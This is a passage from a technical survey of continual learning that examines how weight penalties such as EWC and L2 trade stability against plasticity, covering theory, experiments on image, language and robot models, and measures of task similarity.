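$$q=\frac{\ln(4Tm^2/v)}{2T},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\approx\frac{2T}{\ln(4Tm^2/v)}$$

With $m=1$ and $v=4$, the best $\lambda$ is about 8.7 for 10 tasks and 43 for 100, a fivefold increase. The exact errors show the cost of using the wrong one:

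| Number of tasks | $\lambda$ | Distance covered per task | Starting error left | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 10.3% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 43 | 2.3% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 10.3% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 43 | 2.3% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The strong penalty makes learning too slow for a short sequence of tasks, but over a long sequence it still allows the model to reach the shared solution and averages out more of the noise than a weaker one would.

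Karpel and colleagues' formula has the same form. With features of variance 1 and $r=n/d$,

$$\lambda^*\approx\frac{2rT}{\ln\left(\dfrac{4rT\lVert w^*\rVert^2}{v_{\text{label}}+(1+r)\,v_{\text{task}}}\right)}$$

where $v_{\text{label}}$ is the variance of the label noise and $v_{\text{task}}$ is the total variance of the task solutions. Greater variation between tasks makes the logarithm smaller and the best $\lambda$ larger. In the one-weight example with 100 tasks, raising $v$ from 4 to 16 raises the best $\lambda$ from 43 to about 63. So when tasks scatter around a shared solution, greater dissimilarity calls for a tighter penalty.

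The best $\lambda$ depends heavily on the noise and on the solution the tasks share, as two limiting cases show. If the tasks have identical solutions and no label noise, the best $\lambda$ approaches zero, because there is nothing to average out. If the solutions vary around zero, where the model starts, the best $\lambda$ is infinite, because the tasks have nothing in common to learn and the model gets the best average score by staying where it started.

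A strong penalty can therefore be optimal by this score and still leave individual tasks poorly learned. Ignoring the variation does no harm if it comes from label noise, but if the tasks really have different solutions, the weights end up near the average of those solutions and the model keeps an error on each task. This error counts as unavoidable under the score because a single set of weights cannot match every solution, but a measure of plasticity would count it as a failure to learn the new task.

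Karpel and colleagues also tested the law on MNIST digits, using a linear model and a network with one hidden layer. The task was always to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the same 500 images, with a random 20% of the labels flipped. In some runs, the rule that produced the labels also varied slightly from task to task. The best $\lambda$ grew roughly as predicted in both models. But these tasks repeated one problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that need different features.

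Karpel and colleagues suggest tuning $\lambda$ on a short sequence and scaling it in proportion to $T$, since other terms may dominate the logarithm. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 would then multiply $\lambda$ by 100, whereas $T/\ln T$ alone gives a factor of 33. But tuning on ten tasks could be misleading. In experiments in a later paper, *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026), which used gradient descent with an L2 penalty on MNIST-based tasks, the near-linear growth appeared only after many tasks.

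### Raising the penalty during the sequence

If the best fixed penalty has to balance early progress against later noise, a penalty that starts loose and tightens might do better. Huszár's accumulating penalty does this. When all tasks have equal importance, the weight after each task is the plain average of the task optima so far. In the example with $v=4$, this leaves an error of 0.04 after 100 tasks, compared with 0.06 for the best fixed penalty.

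Levinstein and colleagues show in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that strengthening the penalty over the task sequence can also help without noise. They consider tasks drawn at random from any collection of linear regression tasks that one set of weights solves exactly. Fitting one task completely can still undo progress on another, because the two tasks' data may constrain overlapping combinations of weights.

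Their results are guarantees about the average training loss for the worst possible collection. After $k$ tasks, the best earlier guarantee without a penalty and regardless of the number of weights shrank as $1/k^{1/4}$. A well-chosen fixed L2 penalty improves this to $\ln k/k$, and an increasing one achieves $1/k$, a rate that no method can beat. The increasing schedule is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2}$$

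where $R$ measures the largest scale of any task's data. For 100 tasks, $\lambda$ starts at $4.3R^2$, doubles just after the halfway point and ends at about $219R^2$. Most of the tightening comes near the end.

With the constants included, the guarantee after 100 tasks is only slightly better for the increasing schedule (0.20) than for a fixed penalty (0.23), in the same units. Levinstein and colleagues also leave open whether training without a penalty could achieve the $1/k$ rate. This is compatible with Karpel and colleagues' finding that noiseless tasks need no penalty, because that finding concerns average performance on random features, not the worst case.

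Levinstein and colleagues relate their schedule to EWC, whose importance weights are often small early on and may grow later. In a long sequence, this weak early protection lets the network learn freely when it has the most left to learn, though some researchers consider it a flaw.

### When unequal importance weights help

The results above concern penalties that treat all weights equally. Karpel and Soudry also ask when a diagonal penalty, which can give each weight a different importance, does better. For tasks with a single shared solution, they find that equal importance is optimal only if every weight must move the same distance from its starting value.

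An L2 penalty, which gives every weight equal importance, can do far worse than a diagonal penalty, which can weight each one differently, when only a few weights need to change. Karpel and Soudry prove that after one noiseless task with fewer examples than weights, the error under the best L2 penalty can be any number of times larger than under a suitable diagonal penalty. The diagonal penalty holds most weights still and frees the few that need to move, so the limited data only has to determine those few. In tests on MNIST images with artificial solutions, a diagonal penalty did substantially better when 100 weights had to move to 1 and the rest had to stay at 0, while equal importance was best when all weights had to move to 1.

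Karpel and Soudry calculated the best diagonal penalty using the solution itself, which a learner does not have, so their result does not show that EWC chooses the right importance weights. EWC's importance weights do not reflect how much each parameter still has to change. In this setting, as in Hiratani's linear model, they are nearly equal, so EWC behaves much like an L2 penalty.

### When the solution moves

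Karpel and Soudry also describe a case in which ever-slower learning is wrong. Their main results concern early stopping without a penalty, where the model takes $N$ gradient steps on each task, with a fixed step size $\eta$, and then moves on. Small steps keep the weights near their previous values, much as a penalty does. In the one-weight model, early stopping covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta)^N$ of the distance to the new optimum, and a penalty covers $1/(1+\lambda)$. For small steps, the two match when $\lambda\approx1/(N\eta)$.

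When task solutions scatter independently around a mean, the best step size shrinks as $\ln T/T$, which corresponds to $\lambda$ growing as $T/\ln T$. The resulting error is nearly the same as under the best L2 penalty. Karpel and Soudry then let the solution oscillate over time:

$$w^*_t=A+\sin(2\pi ft)\,B$$

Here $A$ is the centre of the oscillation, $B$ its size and direction, and $f$ its frequency. They derived the error for an endless sequence and searched numerically for the step size that minimises it. The best step size stayed well above zero, so the model should keep adapting at a steady rate no matter how many tasks it has seen.

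They did not prove that early stopping and L2 penalties remain equivalent when the solution oscillates. In the one-weight model, though, either method can produce any given fraction of movement, so the conclusion carries over. Suppose the optimum alternates between 1 and −1, with noise of variance $v$. After many tasks, the expected squared distance from the latest task's noise-free optimum is

$$(1-u)^2+vu,\qquad u=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}$$

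For $v=1$, the best $\lambda$ is 0.5, with an error of 0.75. Both no penalty and an infinitely strong one give an error of 1. The length of the sequence no longer matters, but once $v$ reaches 2, the noise outweighs the movement and the best penalty is again infinitely strong.

The choice of score is just as important. Karpel and Soudry count only tasks from the same phase of the oscillation as the last one, so their score measures how well the model handles current conditions. If the one-weight model had to do well on all past tasks, its error would be $1+u^2+vu$, and it would do best by staying at zero, halfway between the two optima. When the solution moves, plasticity helps only if the model may forget the conditions that no longer apply.

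Setting the decay factor $\delta$ in online EWC therefore involves an assumption about whether the tasks share a solution. With $\delta=1$, the weights approach a running average, which suits tasks that vary around one shared solution. With a smaller $\delta$, they keep moving a fraction $1-\delta$ of the way to each new optimum, which suits a solution that moves. In the one-weight examples, a steady fraction of 2.3% ($\delta=0.977$) is best for 100 noisy tasks with a shared solution, while the alternating tasks need a fraction of two thirds ($\delta=0.33$).

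One dissimilar task is not enough to determine the right penalty strength. Its distant optimum may be an unusually large deviation from a solution the tasks still share, in which case the penalty should be strong, or the first sign that the shared solution has moved, in which case it should be weak. Later tasks can help distinguish these cases, and some Bayesian methods are designed to detect such a change before letting the model forget.

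## Experiments on how much penalties reduce adaptation

Most experiments with weight penalties report only accuracy averaged over all tasks, which can hide poor learning of new ones. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports stability and plasticity separately for EWC applied to a large pretrained image model on four datasets.

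### EWC on a pretrained image model

Applying EWC to every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because training must keep the old weights and an importance weight for each. The new method, EWC-LoRA, saves memory through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns only a change to it, written as the product of two small matrices:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + AB$$

For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights and a rank of 10, $A$ and $B$ together have 15,360 entries instead of 589,824. Since $AB$ is the distance the weights have moved from their old values, the EWC penalty becomes

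$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$$

After each task, the method merges $AB$ into $W$, adds the task's Fisher information to a running total that decays by a factor of 0.9, and starts the next task with a new $A$ and $B$.

Zheng and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of photographs. They divided each dataset into tasks with different classes, and the model had to choose among all the classes seen so far. DomainNet mixes six visual styles, ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong. Plasticity is the model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of a reference model trained only on that task. Stability is the share of a task's best accuracy that remains at the end of training. Both are percentages, averaged over five runs.

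| Data | Tasks | Plasticity, no penalty | Plasticity, EWC | Stability, no penalty | Stability, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 10 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 78.6 | 95.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 97.6 | 92.8 | 85.6 | 89.5 |

The penalty lowered plasticity by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, 4.1 on DomainNet, 6.3 on ImageNet-R and 4.8 on ImageNet-A. Stability and final accuracy rose on all four datasets.

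These results don't establish that the penalty reduces adaptation more when tasks are less alike, because the experiments didn't vary similarity alone. CIFAR-100 is the most uniform of the four datasets, but the runs also differed in difficulty, number of classes per task, the rank of $A$ and $B$, and training length, which ranged from 5 passes through the data on DomainNet to 50 on ImageNet-R. All four runs used $\lambda=10^7$, but this doesn't make the penalties equally strong, because importance weights shrink when a network is confident. This network was most accurate on CIFAR-100, so the penalty may have been weakest there.

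The shared output layer also complicates the comparison. A network that retains the old classes is more likely to misclassify a new image as one of them than a network that has partly forgotten them, so part of the fall in plasticity may reflect better retention rather than poorer learning.

The ImageNet-A figures are also hard to reconcile. Multiplying stability by plasticity gives a rough estimate of final accuracy relative to the reference. This estimate is about 83% both with and without the penalty, but final accuracy was 59.9% with EWC and 40.0% without. The stability reported for the unpenalised model looks too high, which makes this row the least reliable of the four.

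Zheng and colleagues suggest that domain shift may limit weight penalties on ImageNet-R, where EWC-LoRA had a smaller advantage over rival methods than on CIFAR-100. But EWC-LoRA's gain over the unpenalised model was larger on ImageNet-R. With 5 tasks, it added 6.2 points of final accuracy there and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, and with 20 tasks it added 14.0 and 10.7. The tasks in ImageNet-R also differ in their classes, not their artistic styles, so the main shift is between the pretraining photographs and the whole dataset. A test of domain shift between tasks would give each task its own style, and they name such settings as future work.

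The largest loss of plasticity in their comparison came from InfLoRA, which has no weight penalty. It gives each task its own low-rank update and confines that update to directions chosen to avoid interfering with earlier tasks. On ImageNet-A, InfLoRA's plasticity was 72.7%, about 25 points below unrestricted LoRA, and its stability was slightly lower than EWC-LoRA's. On DomainNet and ImageNet-R, it kept more plasticity than EWC-LoRA. Restricting the direction of weight changes can therefore reduce plasticity more than penalising their size, but not on every dataset.

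Zheng and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 10 to $10^{10}$. As expected, larger values favoured stability over plasticity, and the best overall results on all four datasets came at around $10^7$. This is only weak evidence that the best penalty strength is independent of task similarity, because the values tested were spread over nine orders of magnitude and a shift in the optimum by a factor of two or three would hardly show.

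### How the Fisher estimate changes the cost

The same experiments show that the loss of plasticity depends on how the importance weights are calculated. Zheng and colleagues compared three versions on the same ten CIFAR-100 tasks:

| Importance weights | Plasticity | Stability | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| Computed once, before training | 94.7 | 93.2 | 83.9 |
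| Separate for $A$ and $B$ | 96.5 | 94.2 | 86.4 |
| For the product $AB$ | 98.0 | 94.5 | 87.9 |

Penalizing $A$ and $B$ separately ignores how the two matrices interact. If an entry of $A$ doubles while the matching entry of $B$ halves, their product stays the same, but the penalties still apply to both changes. Computing the importance weights once, on the original model, is even worse. The researchers suggest that this estimate includes sensitivity in the frozen weights, which is irrelevant to what LoRA can change.

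The worst importance estimate reduced plasticity by 4.1 points and the best by 0.9, and the worst also gave slightly less stability. This 3.2-point difference is as large as the one between CIFAR-100 and DomainNet in the main results. A poor importance estimate can therefore appear to reduce plasticity as much as a change of dataset does, so a low score on a dissimilar task doesn't by itself show that dissimilarity is the cause.

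The best $\lambda$ also depends on how accurately the method computes the Fisher information. EWC-LoRA normally uses a shortcut that considers only the correct labels. An exact calculation on 500 random examples gave a final accuracy of 88.3%, against 87.9% with the shortcut, and its best $\lambda$ was $10^5$ instead of $10^7$. Using $\lambda=10^7$ with the exact calculation would therefore make the penalty about a hundred times too strong. Van de Ven found a similar mismatch in small networks.

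Decaying old importance weights had a smaller effect. In single runs on CIFAR-100, plasticity was 97.7% without decay and 98.4% with a decay factor of 0.7, and stability barely changed. Stability fell clearly only when the penalty covered just the latest task. It dropped from about 94.5% to 91.8%, while plasticity rose to 99.1%. Ten similar tasks require little of a pretrained model's capacity, so longer sequences could show a larger effect.

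### Pretraining and plain L2 penalties

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced EWC partly because a plain L2 penalty prevented their network from learning a second task. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) shows that this result depends on the starting weights. The paper compares weight penalties on a sequence of ten image tasks, with no old examples stored. With random starting weights, the penalties kept forgetting low, but accuracy was also low. With pretrained weights, forgetting was low and accuracy was high, and plain L2 did better than EWC. The penalties worked in this setting only after the researchers removed the softmax, which turns the scores of all classes into probabilities, so that raising one lowers the others.

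A network that starts from random weights learns features for the first task alone, and the penalty then protects those features whether or not later tasks can use them. Pretraining on many kinds of images supplies features that suit most of the later tasks, so the weights need to change less and the network can learn those tasks even under a uniform penalty. This fits the results of Lubana and colleagues, whose pretrained networks also did well with equal importance weights. This explanation also suggests that adaptation depends more on how similar the new task is to everything the network has learned, including in pretraining, than on how similar it is to the previous task.

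*Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024) finds that EWC and Synaptic Intelligence improve methods that adapt pretrained models by training a small number of weights, and make the results less sensitive to that number. But a benchmark on which a pretrained model already does well is a poor test of whether these penalties hinder learning. A harder test would use tasks where the pretrained features help little.

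### Image sequences with similar and dissimilar tasks

In the doctoral thesis *Continual Learning and Forgetting in Deep Learning Models*, El Khatib (2020) compared sequences of similar-looking image tasks with sequences of dissimilar ones. Without protection against forgetting, average forgetting was 12.5% when all tasks came from CIFAR-10 and 10.4% when CIFAR-10 followed STL-10, another set of photographs. It was 29% when handwritten Japanese characters followed CIFAR-10, and 39.1% when handwritten digits followed photographs of house numbers. Each task had its own output layer, so the differences arose mainly in the shared layers.

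The last pair caused the most forgetting, even though both tasks require recognising digits. In Hiratani's linear model, by contrast, new features with old rules were harmless. The network therefore forgot more when tasks were dissimilar, which is a reason to protect it more. The figures do not show how protection affects learning of the new task.

In one experiment in the thesis, ten two-class tasks alternated between CIFAR-10 photographs and Japanese characters. Plain L2 had high intransigence, meaning difficulty learning new tasks, at every penalty strength tested. EWC could keep forgetting low while only slightly reducing new learning, even though every task was very unlike the one before.

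On a sequence of 20 tasks, each with five CIFAR-100 classes of photographs of everyday objects and scenes, EWC retained the first two tasks well but failed to learn tasks 18 to 20 adequately. El Khatib tracked how far the network's internal representations moved during each task and found large changes early in the sequence and small ones later. By the later tasks, most weights were important to some earlier task, and EWC behaved much like a plain L2 penalty.

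EWC had more trouble with a long sequence of similar tasks than with a shorter sequence of dissimilar ones. The comparison isn't clean, because two-class tasks are easier than five-class ones and training stopped after 400 steps per task. Still, it suggests that the number of existing constraints can matter more than how different the next task is, as Masse and colleagues also found over 100 tasks.

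### Language models

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested EWC with LoRA on two language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They used two benchmarks. TRACE is a sequence of eight very different tasks, including Chinese stance detection, code completion, arithmetic and German text simplification, and MedCL has ten biomedical tasks. The table gives the mean score across tasks, measured first immediately after training on each task and then after training on all of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 100 throughout.

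| Model and tasks | New-task score, no penalty | New-task score, EWC | Final score, no penalty | Final score, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TRACE | 0.564 | 0.584 | 0.379 | 0.524 |
| Gemma, MedCL | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.482 | 0.477 |
| Llama, TRACE | 0.607 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.564 |

At this strength, EWC did little harm to new learning. On Gemma, the new-task score rose slightly on the diverse benchmark and fell slightly on the biomedical one, the opposite of what one would expect if dissimilar tasks suffered most. The benchmarks used different learning rates and scoring methods, so these small differences don't support a firm conclusion. Llama lost about 5% of its new-task score on the same tasks that Gemma learned without loss. One possible reason is that, without EWC, Gemma forgot much more than Llama did, so EWC may have preserved features that helped Gemma learn later tasks, which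 would offset the penalty's restriction on new learning.

A stronger penalty did hinder learning. With $\lambda=10^4$, Gemma kept 99% of each TRACE score to the end, but its mean new-task score was only 0.412, or 27% below the unpenalised model. This figure comes from a single run. Ning and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ because it gave the best overall score on validation data, as most researchers would. Choosing $\lambda$ this way usually rules out penalties strong enough to block learning, so published comparisons mostly show penalties already tuned to avoid the problem.

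Ning and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the fact that a single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated concepts, so protecting its weights for one task restricts others. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond mostly to one concept. They selected the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher importance for one task and measured the overlap between the directions these neurons write to and each task's features. On TRACE, the overlap with another task's features was 91% as large as the overlap with the protected task's own features. On MedCL, it was 96% as large. When they protected features instead of neurons, the figures fell to 43% and 61%.

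If these ratios reflect what EWC does, its importance weights hardly distinguish one task from another, and the penalty should restrain a dissimilar task almost as much as a similar one. However, the measurement is indirect because it compares directions inside the model rather than tracking how much EWC held back any feature during training. Real EWC also gives each weight its own importance rather than fully protecting a fixed 5% of neurons.

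Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, ran EWC on four language models, with the eight TRACE tasks in three different orders. They report the final average and the average change on earlier tasks since learning them. With eight tasks, the mean new-task score follows from the two:

$$\text{new-task score}=\text{final average}-\frac{7}{8}\times\text{average change on earlier tasks}$$

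By this calculation, EWC lowered the new-task score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The effect varied widely with task order, ranging on Llama 3 from a loss of 6.8 points in one order to a gain of 5.4 in another order of the same tasks. The penalty also gave earlier tasks little protection, reducing their average drop from 13.0 to 9.6 points. These results show that a weak penalty lowers new-task scores only slightly on average, and that task order can matter much more than the penalty.

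### Robot tasks

Some of the clearest signs of hindered learning come from older experiments in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. *Continual World* (2021) introduced a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as pushing or opening objects one after another. One version has ten tasks, and a longer version runs through the same ten twice. The benchmark measures forward transfer by comparing the whole learning curve on a task with that of a network trained on the task from scratch. Forward transfer is positive if earlier tasks sped up learning and negative if they slowed it.

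Plain L2 forgot almost nothing on the benchmark (a forgetting score of 0.02), but its forward transfer was −0.71. Only two methods, ordinary fine-tuning (0.20) and PackNet (0.19), had positive transfer, and EWC was not one of them. PackNet freezes a separate set of weights for each finished task and leaves the rest free.

A follow-up, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports results for both sequences:

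| Method | Forward transfer, 10 tasks | Forward transfer, 20 tasks | Final success, 10 tasks | Final success, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 | −0.34 | −0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| EWC | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| PackNet | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

ClonEx-SAC stores old examples and trains the network to keep imitating its earlier behaviour on them. Its strong positive transfer shows that the earlier tasks could help considerably with later ones. Networks with a weight penalty benefited little from them, and with L2 the robot learned more slowly than it did with no prior experience. Unequal importance weights made a large difference here, unlike in the image experiments with pretrained models. The robot networks started from random weights, which fits the explanation that pretraining makes plain L2 acceptable.

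Less familiar tasks can't explain the fall in EWC's transfer from 0.04 to −0.15, since the second half of the longer sequence only repeated the first. *Continual World* reports that transfer also fell with fine-tuning, from 0.32 in the first ten tasks to 0.08 in the second ten. Fine-tuning has no penalty, so something else was making these networks worse at learning. This makes it less certain that accumulated constraints caused EWC's decline.

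The same paper tested sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, in which A alone made C easier to learn and B alone helped little or even hindered it. Placing B between A and C reduced the benefit of A, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting, including PackNet. So when a model learns C poorly after a dissimilar B, the weight penalty isn't necessarily the cause.

### Loss of plasticity without a penalty

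*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) showed, on thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, that long training can severely reduce a network's plasticity even without a penalty. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes part of this loss to the growth of the weights. Many networks contain normalisation layers that rescale their inputs, so multiplying the preceding weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. However, a training step of a given size then changes the direction of those weights only a tenth as much, so learning slows. Raising the learning rate again can restore much of the lost plasticity.

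Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned.

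At first, experience with other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese, but further training eventually made every one of them worse at it. The smallest models began to decline after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins approximately follows

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger lasts less than seven times as long. For a billion parameters, the fitted curve predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

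Three of the models lost plasticity even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, without abrupt changes between tasks. The effect was fairly small, and differences between languages often obscured it. For instance, models learned Vietnamese better just after training on English than just after training on Japanese. The most recent task could therefore affect learning more than the gradual decline in plasticity did.

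In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, earlier training alone could account for only a little of the apparent reduction in adaptation under EWC. Their unpenalised model retained between 97.6% and 99.6% of the reference plasticity, so earlier training alone reduced plasticity by at most 2.4 points, and EWC reduced it by several more on three of the four datasets. In the robot experiments, earlier training may account for a much larger share, because fine-tuning lost most of its forward transfer between the first and second halves of the sequence.

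### A pull towards zero

Weight decay, a standard part of training, is also a weight penalty, but it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards an anchor. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 performed better after fine-tuning. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best value tested was 1.0.

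In some cases, the more adaptable model had a higher pretraining loss. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Weight decay and EWC act differently on a weight that has grown large. Suppose a weight reaches 5 during the first task. Weight decay keeps shrinking it unless the new task requires it to be large. EWC exerts no force while the weight stays at 5 and pulls it back if it shrinks. If large weights slow learning, EWC can prolong the problem by preserving them. But holding weights near their old values also keeps them from growing further. Han and colleagues studied a pull towards zero, not towards old weights, so their results don't show which effect is larger under EWC.

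Pulling weights towards zero can also do harm. *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (2021) shows that weight decay can leave weights in successive layers "mutually frozen". For example, in a chain of two weights with output $w_2w_1x$, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Once weight decay has shrunk both to 0.01, each receives a hundredth of the gradient it would get if the other were 1, so neither can easily grow back.

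Frozen weights make a network less sensitive to irrelevant variation in its inputs, which helps when the next task relies on the same features. They can also stop the network from learning a task that needs very different features. The paper found that resetting frozen connections improved learning on various image tasks, and that the benefit depended on how much the new images differed from the old ones and how many new images there were.

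Frozen weights are the rival explanation that is hardest to distinguish from EWC's penalty, because they also make dissimilar tasks harder to learn. They would barely move because the new task gives them almost no gradient, not because EWC holds them in place. EWC measures a weight's importance by averaging squared gradients, so the importance of a frozen weight, and therefore the penalty for moving it, is close to zero. Removing the penalty would not help, but resetting the weights might.

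The two findings on weight decay are compatible. Han and colleagues found that extreme values, such as 10, can badly damage pretraining, and they drew their conclusion about plasticity only from models that had pretrained reasonably well. Moderate decay can keep weights adaptable, but decay that switches off whole connections removes features that a later task may need.

### Where plasticity is measured

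Accuracy on a new task depends on both the internal features and the output layer that reads them. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. They scored language models in three ways: with the output layer trained along with the model, with a new output layer (a probe) trained on the model's frozen features, and by how well the features of different classes separate without any output layer. For each measure, they compared how much a model gained from training on a new task with how well it retained the old ones.

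| What the score measures | Mean correlation between gain and retention | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained output layer | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| New probe | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Separation of features | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

Measuring the features directly showed a trade-off between stability and plasticity in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and metric, but measuring with the trained output layer or a probe showed no consistent trade-off. Part of the negative relation is built into the formulas, because the score immediately after training counts positively towards the gain and negatively towards retention. This applies to all three measures, so it doesn't explain why they differ so much.

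Many apparent failures were in the output layer. Retraining only that layer closed 96–99% of the gap to joint training for methods that replay old examples or imitate the old model's outputs, and about three quarters of the gap for plain fine-tuning. Gains measured through the trained output layer can also be misleadingly large. They sometimes exceeded 80 points, mainly because the layer had no meaningful outputs for the new classes before training.

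Kim and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with replay and imitation, so their percentages may not apply to weight penalties. The distinction between poor features and a poor output layer still applies. If a penalised network scores poorly on a new task but a probe on its features scores well, the penalty has not prevented the hidden layers from learning what the task needs. The problem is in the output layer, and loosening the penalty on the hidden weights would not fix it.

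### A controlled comparison

To test whether a penalty hinders dissimilar tasks more than similar ones, an experiment has to vary only the similarity between the old and new tasks. The simplest way is to train a network on one task, save its weights and importance weights, and start every new task from them. The penalty then has the same anchor, importance weights and $\lambda$ for every new task.

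The new tasks should also be equally difficult. Digit images make this possible if the network's first layer connects every pixel to every unit. Shuffling some or all of the pixels changes the features, but an untrained network of this kind can learn shuffled digits as easily as normal ones. Reassigning some of the ten labels changes the rule without making the digits harder to tell apart. An experimenter could therefore vary features and rules separately or together.

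Each new task then needs three runs: one with the penalty, one that starts from the same weights without it, and one in a fresh network. Invented accuracies show why both references are necessary:

| New task | Fresh network | Old weights, no penalty | Old weights, penalty | Effect of earlier training | Cost of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 94% | 96% | 95% | +2 | 1 |
| Dissimilar | 94% | 91% | 87% | −3 | 4 |

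The penalised network scores 7 points lower than the fresh network on the dissimilar task. The penalty accounts for 4 of those points and earlier training for the other 3, so a comparison with the fresh network alone would overstate the penalty's effect. The relevant measure is how much more the penalty lowers the score on the dissimilar task than on the similar one, which here is 3 points.

All runs should continue until accuracy stops improving and record the whole learning curve. A probe on the hidden features would show where any loss of accuracy arises. The experiment should also cover several values of $\lambda$ and several first-task networks, because how much EWC hinders later learning can depend on how far the hidden units specialised. Existing studies cover parts of this design. Hiratani's digit experiment controlled similarity but did not report the error on the new task after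 training. Shan and colleagues reported that error for different values of $\lambda$, but used a uniform penalty and fully dissimilar tasks.

According to the linear theory, if EWC's importance weights work nearly as well as the full Fisher matrix, shuffling all the pixels should barely increase how much the penalty reduces adaptation, while reassigning the labels of familiar images should increase it a lot. If the importance weights work more like plain L2, both changes should increase it.

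## Measures of task similarity

Choosing a penalty strength for a new task requires predicting whether learning it will change weights that earlier tasks use. Few similarity measures predict this directly. Most compare datasets or test whether an old model's features suit new data, and some rate two tasks as identical even when they require opposite answers to the same inputs.

### Conflict between gradients

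Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the old and new losses:

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A^Tg_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

Gradient alignment is the inner product of $g_A$ and $g_B$, the loss gradients for tasks A and B. If it is positive, a small gradient step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. If it is negative, the step raises the other loss. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato check the sign throughout training using stored examples of earlier tasks, which requires an extra gradient computation for each task. Alignment is least informative just before task B begins, because the weights are then at a minimum of task A's loss, so $g_A$ is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise.

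EWC already stores what is needed to avoid this problem. At a minimum, curvature determines how much the old loss rises, so a step of size $\eta$ down the new task's gradient raises task A's loss by approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i F_i\,g_{B,i}^2$$

The sum is large when the new task pushes hard on important weights, and computing it requires no old data. In the earlier example with two weights, where task B's loss was lowest at (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 10), the sum is 16, 0 or 1, respectively. The loss on task B that remained under the penalty was 2, 0 or 0.125, an eighth of the sum in each case.

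The match is exact only if the new loss has the same curvature in every direction. In a real network, the initial gradient may poorly predict where the weights will end up, and errors in the importance weights carry over to the score. A new output layer starts with random weights that determine the first gradient, so the learner would have to train that layer alone before computing the score.

### Task2Vec

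Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of two tasks inside the network that was learning them. *Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) turns a similar idea into a general measure by using one fixed "probe" network, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, for every task. For each task, the method trains only a new output layer, computes the diagonal Fisher information of the weights below that layer, and averages the values within each filter (a group of weights that detects one visual pattern). The result is a vector with one number per filter.

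For two tasks with vectors $F_a$ and $F_b$, the distance is

$$d(F_a,F_b)=1-\cos\left(\frac{F_a}{F_a+F_b},\frac{F_b}{F_a+F_b}\right)$$

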